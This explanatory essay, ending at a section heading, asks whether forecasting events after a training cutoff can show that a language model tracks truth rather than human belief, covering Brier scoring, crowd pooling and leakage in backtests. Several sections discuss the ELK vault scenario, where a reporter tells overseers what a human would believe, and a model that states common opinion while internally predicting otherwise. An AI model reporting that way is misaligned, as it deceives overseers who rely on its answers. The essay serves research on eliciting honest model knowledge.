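# Forecasting events after a training cutoff as a test of whether language models track truth beyond human belief

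## The question and the terms of the test

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from people. It first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. In a later stage, people called labelers supply or grade training data, and training makes the replies they favour more likely. Mathematics and code are a partial exception, because a program can often check the answer. In other subjects, both stages tie the model's answers to what people write and approve of, and only indirectly to what is true.

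People are right about most settled matters, so the model's indirect tie to the truth usually does no harm. But it leaves open whether the model has learned to report what is true or what people believe. One way to find out is to have the model forecast events that had not happened when its training ended.

### Two models with the same answers

A language model that answers a question correctly could be either a truth-tracker or a human-belief simulator. A truth-tracker's answers follow what is or will be the case, including where no human knows it. A human-belief simulator's answers follow what some person or group of people would believe. If asked which country won the men's football World Cup in 2022, both would answer Argentina, and a labeler who watched the final would give them the same reward. Asking more questions whose answers people already know would not distinguish the two.

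Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed a version of this problem at the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what will happen, and another part, the reporter, answers the owners' questions about whether the diamond is safe. The reporter might be a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's own understanding into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. If the labelers never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answers to the training questions and have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so the data favour neither. If the labelers do make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

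Christiano gives a further reason for worry in a blog post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A system that already has to predict people can reuse the same machinery to answer questions. Language models largely fit this description, because they first learn to predict what people write. Christiano also reports that many optimists among machine-learning researchers expect future models, if smart enough, to generalise towards honest answers, and they may be right.

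A direct translator is not quite a truth-tracker, though, because it can faithfully translate a mistaken picture of the world and so be honest but wrong. Checking answers against the facts measures their accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of honesty.

Even on settled questions, a model that tracks truth will answer differently from one that simulates human belief when a common belief is false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, against 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the falsehoods from human text. Those results are for models from 2021, but the method is still limited because somebody had to know the right answers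 to write the key. A model that passes may have learned to track truth, or it may simulate better-informed people.

### Why an event after the cutoff differs

A useful test question is one that nobody can answer when the model does but that anybody can check later. The vault example fails the second condition, because if a thief's trick with the cameras fools every human, no human ever corrects the reporter. Questions about future events meet both conditions. For example, nobody knows who will win the 2030 World Cup, but anybody can check after the final. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about training data, arguing that the passage of time provides labels without an annotator.

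A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to have entered its training data.

1. A human-belief simulator answers as some person or group would, so its answers are only as accurate as the beliefs it simulates.
2. If an event falls after the training cutoff, no training text reports the outcome, and no labeler knew it.
3. People nevertheless hold opinions about the event in advance, and a simulator can reproduce those opinions.
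4. The event then happens or fails to happen, whatever the labelers expected.
5. Suppose that over many such events a model's forecasts come closer to the outcomes than the human beliefs it could be simulating. Then its answers follow something beyond those beliefs.
6. Such a record is therefore evidence that the model is, at least in part, a truth-tracker.

The third premise is easy to overlook, but the test fails without it. Labelers who did not know an outcome may still have had a view about it. If everyone expects the incumbent to win an election, a model that correctly predicts the win has done no more than a simulator of human beliefs could do. The model must be more accurate than the relevant people, so the test needs a way to score forecasts and a decision about whose beliefs to compare them with.

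### Four dates, two kinds of test

A forecasting test has three dates besides the training cutoff. The as-of date is the day up to which the forecaster may use information. The forecast date is the day the forecaster commits to a probability. The resolution date is the day the question is officially settled as yes or no.

A real question from ForecastBench makes the order easier to see. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced this public benchmark of forecasting questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In the round of September 28, 2025, forecasters had to predict whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley on October 28. Suppose a model's training data stop at the end of January 2025, and someone asks it the same question again a year later.

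| | Live test | Backtest, one year on |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | January 31, 2025 | January 31, 2025 |
| As-of date | September 28, 2025 | September 28, 2025 |
| Forecast date | September 28, 2025 | September 28, 2026 |
| Resolution date | October 28, 2025 | October 28, 2025 |

In a live test, the forecaster records its answer before the outcome exists. In a backtest, the question has already resolved, and the tester has the model forecast as if from an earlier as-of date. The right-hand column shows a forecast made eleven months after the answer became public. A backtest is only as reliable as the measures that keep information from those eleven months away from the model, and any way that information reaches the model counts as leakage.

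*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls the live test the gold standard, but explains that researchers often do without it because it can take months or years, while a backtest gives its result at once. ForecastBench is a live test. Its organisers fix the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey humans on the same questions, and give the teams that enter models only the last 24 hours. Questions drawn from statistical series then resolve at eight intervals, from seven days to ten years later.

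Even the first row of the table is less reliable than it looks. Developers publish a cutoff to warn users when a model's answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that a test is free of leaked information. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model's release date is a safe upper bound on the latest date its knowledge could reach, provided the developer does not later add news to the system prompt.

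### Scoring a probability

A single outcome doesn't make an 80% forecast right or wrong. Such forecasts are usually measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, averaged over questions. The value of *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who claims to know nothing, and so says 0.5 every time, always scores 0.25.

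A forecaster cannot improve its expected score by shading its honest estimate. Let *q* be the event's true probability. The score is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster says, and it vanishes when *p* equals *q*. If the true probability is 0.7, saying 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, saying 0.9 costs 0.25, and saying 1 costs 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster lands on the right side of 50%, lacks it, since 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same credit. (The guarantee concerns the average score. Somebody who cares only about finishing first in a large field may do better by gambling, for example by treating one party's election victory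 as certain and answering every related question accordingly.)

No forecaster who knows only the probabilities can remove the leftover term, *q*(1 − *q*). It is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so a person who knows nothing except that such events are rare gets a very good score on them. A Brier score on its own is therefore little evidence of skill. Scott Alexander makes the same complaint about percentages in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), since a perfect record is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

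A good score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. Calibration means that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Paleka and colleagues separate the two with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals, asking of each one whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred succeeds, but has no idea who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true, but her forecast is clearly more useful. It also has a better Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster. A model that has learned only how often events of a certain kind happen can therefore be well calibrated,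 but to count as tracking the truth about particular events, it has to identify which ones are more likely to happen.

Published scores use two scales, because some forecasters add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *How much better can we get*, a set of slides by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, lists typical forecasters at about 0.39 and the best group at about 0.14 on the doubled scale, or roughly 0.20 and 0.07 on the scale used above.

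### Whose beliefs to beat

The easiest human forecaster to beat is a single layperson with no special record. The next easiest is the crowd forecast, which combines many people's forecasts into one probability, usually by taking the median. It tends to do better than a single layperson because some individual errors cancel. For ForecastBench's first human baseline, in 2024, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200, so that every question received at least 40 answers. The median of the public's forecasts scored 0.121.

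A superforecaster is harder to beat. The term comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recount in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that IARPA supported five university teams in four successive geopolitical tournaments, and that their own team, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin each year. The project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. At the end of each year it put the top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, together in elite teams. If they had reached the top by luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. It stayed high year after year, so a good part of their success was due to skill.

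Superforecasters' advantage over professional intelligence analysts is less certain than its reputation suggests. In a like-for-like comparison, the amateurs had a 10% edge, which was not statistically significant. Institute for Progress' *can policymakers trust forecasters* traces the popular claim of a 30% edge to a study that combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'.

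The median forecast of a panel of superforecasters is an even harder benchmark to beat. The median of the 39 superforecasters whom Karger and colleagues surveyed in 2024 scored 0.096 on the questions where the public's median scored 0.121. A model trained on the writing of millions of people could be simulating a pool of beliefs rather than one person's, so the panel is a more telling comparison than a single forecaster, though it would be unfair as a contest between individuals.

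Both of those scores partly measure agreement with other people rather than with events, because Karger and colleagues scored unresolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites against the site's current crowd forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so in July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* used a statistical extrapolation to compare new systems with them. The Institute admits that this method grows less reliable over time.

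The price in a busy prediction market usually ranks highest. Traders there buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 30 cents can be read as the traders' collective estimate that the event has about a 30% chance of happening. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so a market with many active traders is hard to beat. Dominus, a forum writer, tested the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 11, 2026 for *The Copier Line*. After he corrected for the number of tests, none beat the market price they were shown, though the superforecaster median came close.

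The order of the last two is not settled. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, compared markets with polls that combine forecasters' stated probabilities, testing each with a small elite crowd and a larger ordinary one. The elite crowds forecast more accurately in both formats, even though the ordinary crowds were three times their size, while markets and polls were statistically tied. Who is forecasting seems to matter more than whether they trade, and a thin market of casual bettors may well be easier to beat than eight superforecasters in a group discussion.

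## What each kind of predictor would forecast

A model that forecasts more accurately than the crowd can't merely be repeating the crowd's forecast. It might still be simulating human belief, though, because some people's beliefs are much more accurate than the median survey answer. It could also be simulating beliefs that people could form but haven't yet.

The human-belief simulator comes in at least four versions:

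- A labeler-imitator forecasts whatever a typical labeler would forecast.
- A median-imitator forecasts whatever the crowd forecast would be.
- A pooler forecasts what people would conclude if they put together everything that each of them knows.
- A report-predictor forecasts what people will say about the event once it is over.

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by the end of June. A typical labeler has seen the bill on the news and says 80%. The median answer of a thousand people is 60%. One of the thousand is an aide who knows that two members are about to switch sides, and another is a clerk who knows that the committee has run out of time. A pooler would use what both know. A report-predictor would forecast what the newspapers will print on July 1, and a truth-tracker would forecast the vote itself.

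### From one labeler to the crowd

A labeler-imitator copies the labeler's mistakes. If labelers overestimate the chance of events that are in the news, so will the model, and its Brier score should be close to that of a single layperson. However, an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates, so reliably beating individual laypeople would not show that a model has learned more than imitation could teach it.

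Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. From about a billion games on the website Lichess, they kept only those of players rated at or below a ceiling, and trained a small language model to predict the next character of the game record. They did not give the model the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. With the ceiling at either 1000 or 1300, the model played at a rating of roughly 1500.

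The improvement comes from how the model picks its moves. A language model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it plays each move about as often as the players did, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting such a model, which is an average of the players it learned from, cannot do better than the best of them. Near temperature 0, it always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among the players. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move tends to win the vote. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably those where a blunder would have lost the game.

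A vote removes only the mistakes that the voters don't share. When the ceiling was 1500, the model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the games in that set varied less, and they found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the ceiling rose. They also say their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

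A model could beat every one of its labellers just by averaging out their errors, which is roughly what a crowd median does. To rule out a model that only imitates the median, a tester has to compare it with the real crowd on the same questions. An imitator should do slightly worse than the crowd because it has to guess the median. If its guesses miss by 5 percentage points in a random direction, they add 0.05², or 0.0025, to its Brier score on average. A model is doing more than imitating if it beats the real median over many questions, or if its forecasts help predict the outcome even for someone who already knows the crowd's forecast.

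### Pooling what people know

Suppose five people each give an event a 50% chance. Each then learns a different fact that is twice as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, which means the fact has a likelihood ratio of 2. Under Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their odds by this ratio, going from even odds to 2 to 1, and so forecasts 67%. The median of their forecasts is also 67%.

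Somebody who had heard all five facts would double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Since that is the correct probability given what the five people know, the expected Brier scores are

median: (0.667 − 0.970)² + 0.970 × 0.030 = 0.121

pool: 0.970 × 0.030 = 0.029.

The pool's score is about a quarter of the median's, even though the pool contains only what the five people already knew between them.

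This case makes the pool look better than it is, because all five facts point the same way. In the next case, each fact points the right way two times in three, so some of the five people lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". The probabilities below are for the outcome the majority favours.

| How the five split | Share of cases | Median | Pool | Median's expected score | Pool's expected score |
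|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 14% | 67% | 97% | 0.121 | 0.029 |
| 4 to 1 | 37% | 67% | 89% | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| 3 to 2 | 49% | 67% | 67% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| All cases | 100% | | | 0.181 | 0.150 |

One of the five alone would score 0.222 on average. The median improves on that by 0.041, and pooling improves on the median by 0.031. So by pooling forecasts, a model could beat both individuals and the crowd's median by a respectable margin without any new information.

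There is good evidence that real crowds leave this kind of room for improvement. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why combined forecasts sit too close to 50%. The first reason affects only the mean. Somebody whose evidence supports 99% can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by many, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The second reason also affects the median. Forecasters know that they are missing information, so they reasonably keep their forecasts closer to 50%. Each of them can be perfectly calibrated while the combined forecast is not extreme enough, just as 67% was right for each of the five people above but too low for the group.

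Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. Baron and colleagues use the formula

t(*p*) = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

which raises the odds to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, nothing changes. In the five-person example, *a* = 5 turns 67% into 97%.

They tried it on forecasts from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, using 80 questions with two possible answers. For people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best exponent for the median was 1.78, which lowered the Brier score by 9%. For everyone else it was 2.34, which lowered the score by 17%. The experts presumably needed less correction because they were missing less information. These gains are slightly overstated, since the exponents were chosen to fit the same 80 questions. But Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability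 predictions using a simple logit model*, also found that an aggregator with one adjustable number beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

Exponents of about 2 are surprisingly small for a crowd in which hundreds of people answered each question. If each person had held separate evidence of equal strength, the right exponent would have been in the hundreds. The exponents were probably small because people shared most of what they knew.

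One complaint in the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* is that how much to extremize is a free choice. Baron and colleagues mention later cases where the best exponent was below 1, which means the crowd's forecast had to be moved towards 50%. A deeper problem is that the individual forecasts alone do not determine the pooled probability. Suppose that public news makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of an event, and that each of five people has a separate private reason for doubt that halves the odds. Each of them says 2 to 1, or 67%, as before, but the pooled odds are now 4 to 32, or 11%. The same five forecasts can pool to 97% or to 11%, depending on what information the five people share.

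A pooler therefore needs the evidence behind people's forecasts, and a language model is well placed to get it. Its training text and any articles it reads before forecasting contain people's reasons as well as their conclusions, often from writers who have never heard of each other. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses the example of a presidential election to show that even readers of the same article can take different things from it. The kind of voting that improved the chess models would not be enough here, because all five people said 67% and a vote would return 67%. *The BIN Model of Forecasting* (Satopää et al.) divides forecasters' errors into bias, noise and partial information. A pooler deals with noise, as a vote does, and also makes up for each person having only part of the information.

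A pooler is hard to rule out, because the model would have to be more accurate than the best possible combination of what people know, and nobody can calculate that combination for a real question. A model could beat the crowd, or even an extremized crowd, and still be a pooler. As the 11% case shows, a pooler can even make a correct forecast on the opposite side of 50% from everyone else.

A tester can make two partial checks. One is to compare the model with forecasters who could exchange their reasons, as the superforecasters' elite teams did. The other is to pick questions on which people have little information to pool, such as the next value of a data series that nobody follows. A model that does well on those questions has found a pattern that no human believed in, though this is less impressive if a simple statistical formula finds the same pattern.

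One could also object that a pooler doesn't simulate human belief, since nobody in the five-person example believes 97%. Christiano and colleagues face a similar difficulty in their vault example. To catch a reporter that simulates a human viewer, they imagine a second person who operates the vault, tries to fool the viewer and then supplies the correct labels. Such a reporter now gets some answers wrong. But another bad reporter could reason within human concepts more thoroughly than any human does. If there are a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, it checks for them all, so it also matches the operator's labels. It fails only when a thief exploits something that no human understands, such as an obscure physical effect in the transistors.

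I think the pooler belongs in the same category as that reporter. It can give people information that none of them had individually, and that may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a bill will pass. But it is no help when the answer depends on something that no human knows even in part.

### What a model predicts and what it says

A model's answers need not reveal what it predicts. The predictor that Christiano and colleagues describe forecasts only what the camera will show if the vault's machinery carries out a given plan. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will have left a convincing fake. Its computation must then represent the theft somewhere, but a reporter that simulates a human does not use that information and answers that the diamond is safe.

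This division roughly matches the two stages of a chatbot's training, although chatbots don't have two separate parts like this. A model might have an accurate internal estimate that the bill has a 20% chance of passing and still output 60% because that is what a well-informed person would say.

If a model's stated forecasts beat those of the relevant humans, that is evidence about both parts. The internal prediction must have had some advantage over the humans' forecasts, and at least some of that advantage must have reached the answer. This evidence applies only to questions like those in the test. A reporter might translate faithfully on questions that somebody will eventually check, particularly if its developers used outcome training, and imitate people on questions that nobody can check.

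Poor forecasts are harder to interpret. A model that only matches the crowd may have no better information than the crowd does, or it may make better predictions internally and still repeat common opinion. The score is the same in both cases, so it can't show that the model's internal predictions follow human belief. Finding out whether they do requires examining the model's internals.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this without human labels, because a model can learn human errors from both imitation and ratings. They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements and searched the model's internal activity for a quantity that behaves as truth should. For instance, if one statement gets a value of 0.9, its opposite should get about 0.1. The resulting classifier was about 4% more accurate on average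 than asking the model directly, and it could still work when a misleading prompt made the model give false answers.

But human opinion follows the same logic. People who think the bill will pass also think it won't fail, so the search could find what a human would say instead of what the model predicts. Burns and colleagues did not set out to separate the two. A tester could try to do so with questions that no human can answer. A quantity that represents human opinion should stay near 50% on those, while the model's own estimate might be confident. This works less well for future events, because people are often confident about them too, but the tester could wait for the outcomes and score each candidate quantity against them.

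Follow-up work has made the original method look less promising than it did in 2022. If a model represents the truth internally in a simple way, ordinary training on correct labels should find that representation too. If the representation is more complicated, a search for logical consistency may well find something else.

Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which a human simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary a great deal without containing any extra knowledge.

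Scoring forecasts of future events would expose this trick. Suppose a person would rightly give an event a 67% chance. A forecast of 67% has an expected Brier score of 0.222. A simulator that picks a possible world at random forecasts 100% two times in three and 0% otherwise, for an expected score of 0.444, which is twice as bad.

### Predicting the report instead of the event

The report-predictor is the hardest of the four to rule out. A forecasting question resolves when a person or program checks an official result, a news story or a table, rarely the event itself, and marks the answer yes or no. A report-predictor forecasts that mark, so it will score at least as well as a truth-tracker with the same information.

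Such a model is easy to imagine, because much training text is news, and a model that learns to predict news learns to predict reports. The human simulator in the vault already predicts reports in a sense, since it forecasts the footage and then what a viewer will conclude from it.

This leaves a gap in the basic argument, because the beliefs people form after an event match its official outcome almost by definition, and no model can be more accurate than those beliefs.

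The gap between reports and events usually matters little, because reports follow events. To predict that newspapers will report a bill's passage, a model mostly has to predict that the bill will pass, and no labeler could have given it that answer before the vote. For the question about Summer McIntosh's world record, predicting what the record tables would show was practically the same as predicting what would happen in the pool. A model with a good record on such questions can predict events, whether it is "really" forecasting the events or the reports of them.

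The difference matters when the report is easier to predict than the fact. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still uncertain, but the owners will predictably believe the diamond is safe either way. A reporter rewarded in training for answering quickly may learn to say that the diamond is safe without working out whether the robber will steal it. Similarly, someone who knows that the ruling party controls the electoral commission can predict the announced winner without knowing how people will vote.

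Cases where the report differs from the fact could therefore, in principle, distinguish a report-predictor from a truth-tracker. Official statistics are an obvious source of such cases, because agencies publish a first estimate and revise it as more data arrive. In a hypothetical downturn, the first estimate of employment misses many of the firms that have closed. That estimate has an 80% chance of showing a rise, but employment has only a 50% chance of actually rising. A tester asks in advance whether employment will rise, without saying which estimate will settle the question.

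| | Forecast | Expected score on the first estimate | Expected score on the accurate revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of first reports | 80% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Truth-tracker | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ranking reverses when the scorer switches to the revised figure. With a gap this large, about 45 independent questions would bring the average difference to twice its standard error. Real tests would usually need more questions, because months in the same downturn are not independent of each other, and the two forecasts will be nearly the same if revisions are as likely to go up as down. But if revisions are predictable, some economists have probably noticed, and a model that anticipates them may only be simulating those economists.

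Misreported outcomes offer a sharper contrast but fewer cases. Before an election, a tester could ask a model who will win the most votes and whom the commission will declare the winner, record its answers, and rescore the first if genuine tallies leak years later. A model that gave different answers and got both right would at least be distinguishing the actual result from the announced one. However, the sample would include only frauds that somebody uncovered, which may be clumsier than the rest.

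Revised statistics and leaked tallies are also human reports, though later and better ones. A model that predicted what historians will say in thirty years would pass every one of these tests, because a correction can only rule out models that predict the reports before it. If nobody ever discovers the truth, as with a theft that no camera or person can detect, a model that predicts reports and a model that tracks the truth give different answers, but nobody can score them.

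## Backtests on resolved questions, and how outcomes get into them

A good backtest score is evidence that a model tracks the truth only if the outcomes were hidden from it, and often some were not.

### How a backtest works

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ran a backtest with 287 questions. One asked whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the quarter before. A test of this kind has five steps:

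1. The tester picks questions whose answers are already public. The UK statistics office released this estimate on August 13, 2026.
2. The tester fixes an earlier as-of date, in this case July 1. The quarter had ended by then, but the estimate was not yet out.
3. The tester picks models whose training cutoffs fall before the as-of date and limits their searches to what people had published by then.
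4. Each model reads what it can find and gives a probability.
5. The tester scores the probabilities against the outcomes and, where possible, scores human forecasts from the same as-of date for comparison.

With a backtest, a researcher can change a system and see the effect on the same day. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran a forecasting system five times on each of 400 questions in one to three hours, for about $250. Backtests also let every system answer the same questions, whereas systems that enter a live test at different times get different ones. Using the same questions makes scores easier to compare, because Murphy attributes 62% of the variation in scores to how hard the questions were.

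### Early claims to match the crowd

In 2024, several papers seemed to show that language models had caught up with human forecasters or soon would. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news before it forecast. It came close to the accuracy of the human crowd on questions from five forecasting sites that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024.

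Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, compared the median forecast of 12 models with the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. This was a live test in which the models answered before the events, so leakage was not a concern. But with 31 questions, only a large difference would be statistically significant, so this result is weak evidence that the two crowds were equally accurate.

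*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a report by Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, made the boldest claim. On 177 questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the crowd, but they rescaled the system's probabilities and not the crowd's. Rescaling can easily change a score by more than the system's 2% lead. In the Good Judgment Project data, extremizing the median lowered a human crowd's score by 9% to 17%.

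The margin is also small enough that it could be due to chance. If the difference between two forecasters' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the average difference over 177 questions has a standard error of about 0.0075, four times the system's lead. An informal attempt to replicate the result failed, and Halawi publicly questioned whether GPT-4o, the model behind the system, really knew nothing about events after its stated cutoff.

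When margins are this small, a little leakage can change which forecaster scores higher. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing the leaks would lower the scores in these papers. They argue that the results are hard to trust because outcomes could have reached the models through the questions, the search engine or training.

### Questions that give away their answers

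Halawi and colleagues' set included a question on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Every question in the set had resolved by January 2024, and this one could only have resolved as "yes" by then, because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036. A forecaster who knows when the test takes place can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about Sudan.

Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had resolved early in this way. In a later benchmark by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for someone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

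Even 3.8% is enough to matter. If a model that would normally score 0.2 on those questions instead gets them all right with certainty, its average score over the whole set falls by 0.038 × 0.2, or about 0.008. That is four times the lead that Phan and colleagues reported on their own questions. The human crowd doesn't get this help, because it forecast before anyone knew which questions would resolve early. A model may not benefit either if it has no information about when the test takes place, although training on similar questions could teach it the pattern.

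Writing questions after the event can also give away the answers. Dai and colleagues had a language model generate questions from news articles, including one on whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. News reports mostly cover things that happen, so a forecaster who recognises this kind of question can lean towards "yes".

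To find out how much such clues reveal about the answers, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier machine-written questions from Dai and colleagues' benchmark and tested it on later ones. The model had no news articles and could not have learned about the events in its original training. It still picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions written by people, it scored 55% on those from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% on those from the play-money market Manifold, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score on the machine-written questions is therefore poor evidence of forecasting ability.

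### Searches that return the future

Most systems in backtests search the web, and they usually rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later information. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to pages from between January and September 2024, returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

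The order of search results can also leak information, even if every page really is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" with a date limit of 2022, articles about conflict in the Middle East ranked high, although most people did not associate the date with that conflict until the 2023 attack. A search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, gave ordinary results that did not mention the battle. The search engine ranks old pages by what people care about today, so a model could learn from the ranking which old stories turned out to matter.

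These are hand-picked cases. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common the problem is. They searched for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with a date limit set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

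On Google, 33% of the pages contained information from after the date limit. At least one page gave a major clue for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, these two figures were 81% and 55%. The grades are not exact. On 134 pages that two people also labelled, the model's grades matched theirs 76% of the time, and most of the mismatches were by one level.

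Some pages had changed since their original date. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, which settled a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The sidebar of a 2016 article linked to a story about a launch in December 2023, which revealed the same answer. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date would not have caught the change. A timeline of US–Iran conflict from 1951 to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

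El Lahib and colleagues then measured how the leaks affect scores. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer, and gave an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, different selections of the pages.

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
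| Only pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model looked excellent when it was given pages that leaked the outcomes, but with clean pages it did barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. For this model and these questions, nearly all the benefit of searching came from leakage.

The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 overstates what would happen in an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had a page with the answer. If the leaks had that effect on 41% of questions and none on the rest, the average would fall to about 0.187. The real effect could be smaller, because a system would find the revealing pages among dozens of others and might overlook them, or larger, because this estimate ignores questions with only a major clue. Even a fraction of the effect would be much larger than the differences between systems and crowds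 in the papers from 2024.

Older questions leak more because web pages have had longer to change. For questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, about 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

### Cutoffs that are not guarantees

Even with search switched off, a model may already have learned the outcome in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric leakage, because a model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Asking only about events after the training cutoff should prevent it, but a developer's stated cutoff may cover only the first stage of training, and user ratings from a later stage can carry newer information.

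Paleka and colleagues give a possible example of leakage in a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked the model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they prefaced the question by telling it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of November 15. They cannot confirm leakage, since in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit, and the model might have guessed the day.

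The instructions a developer adds to each conversation can also include information from after the model's training cutoff. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

Researchers can also design a test around the wrong cutoff. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the real-money prediction market Polymarket. Their "post-cutoff" questions resolved on or after June 30, 2025, but three of the four Claude models they tested had later stated cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a stated cutoff of January 2026, and about two in five of the "post-cutoff" questions had resolved before then.

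### Forecasts without search

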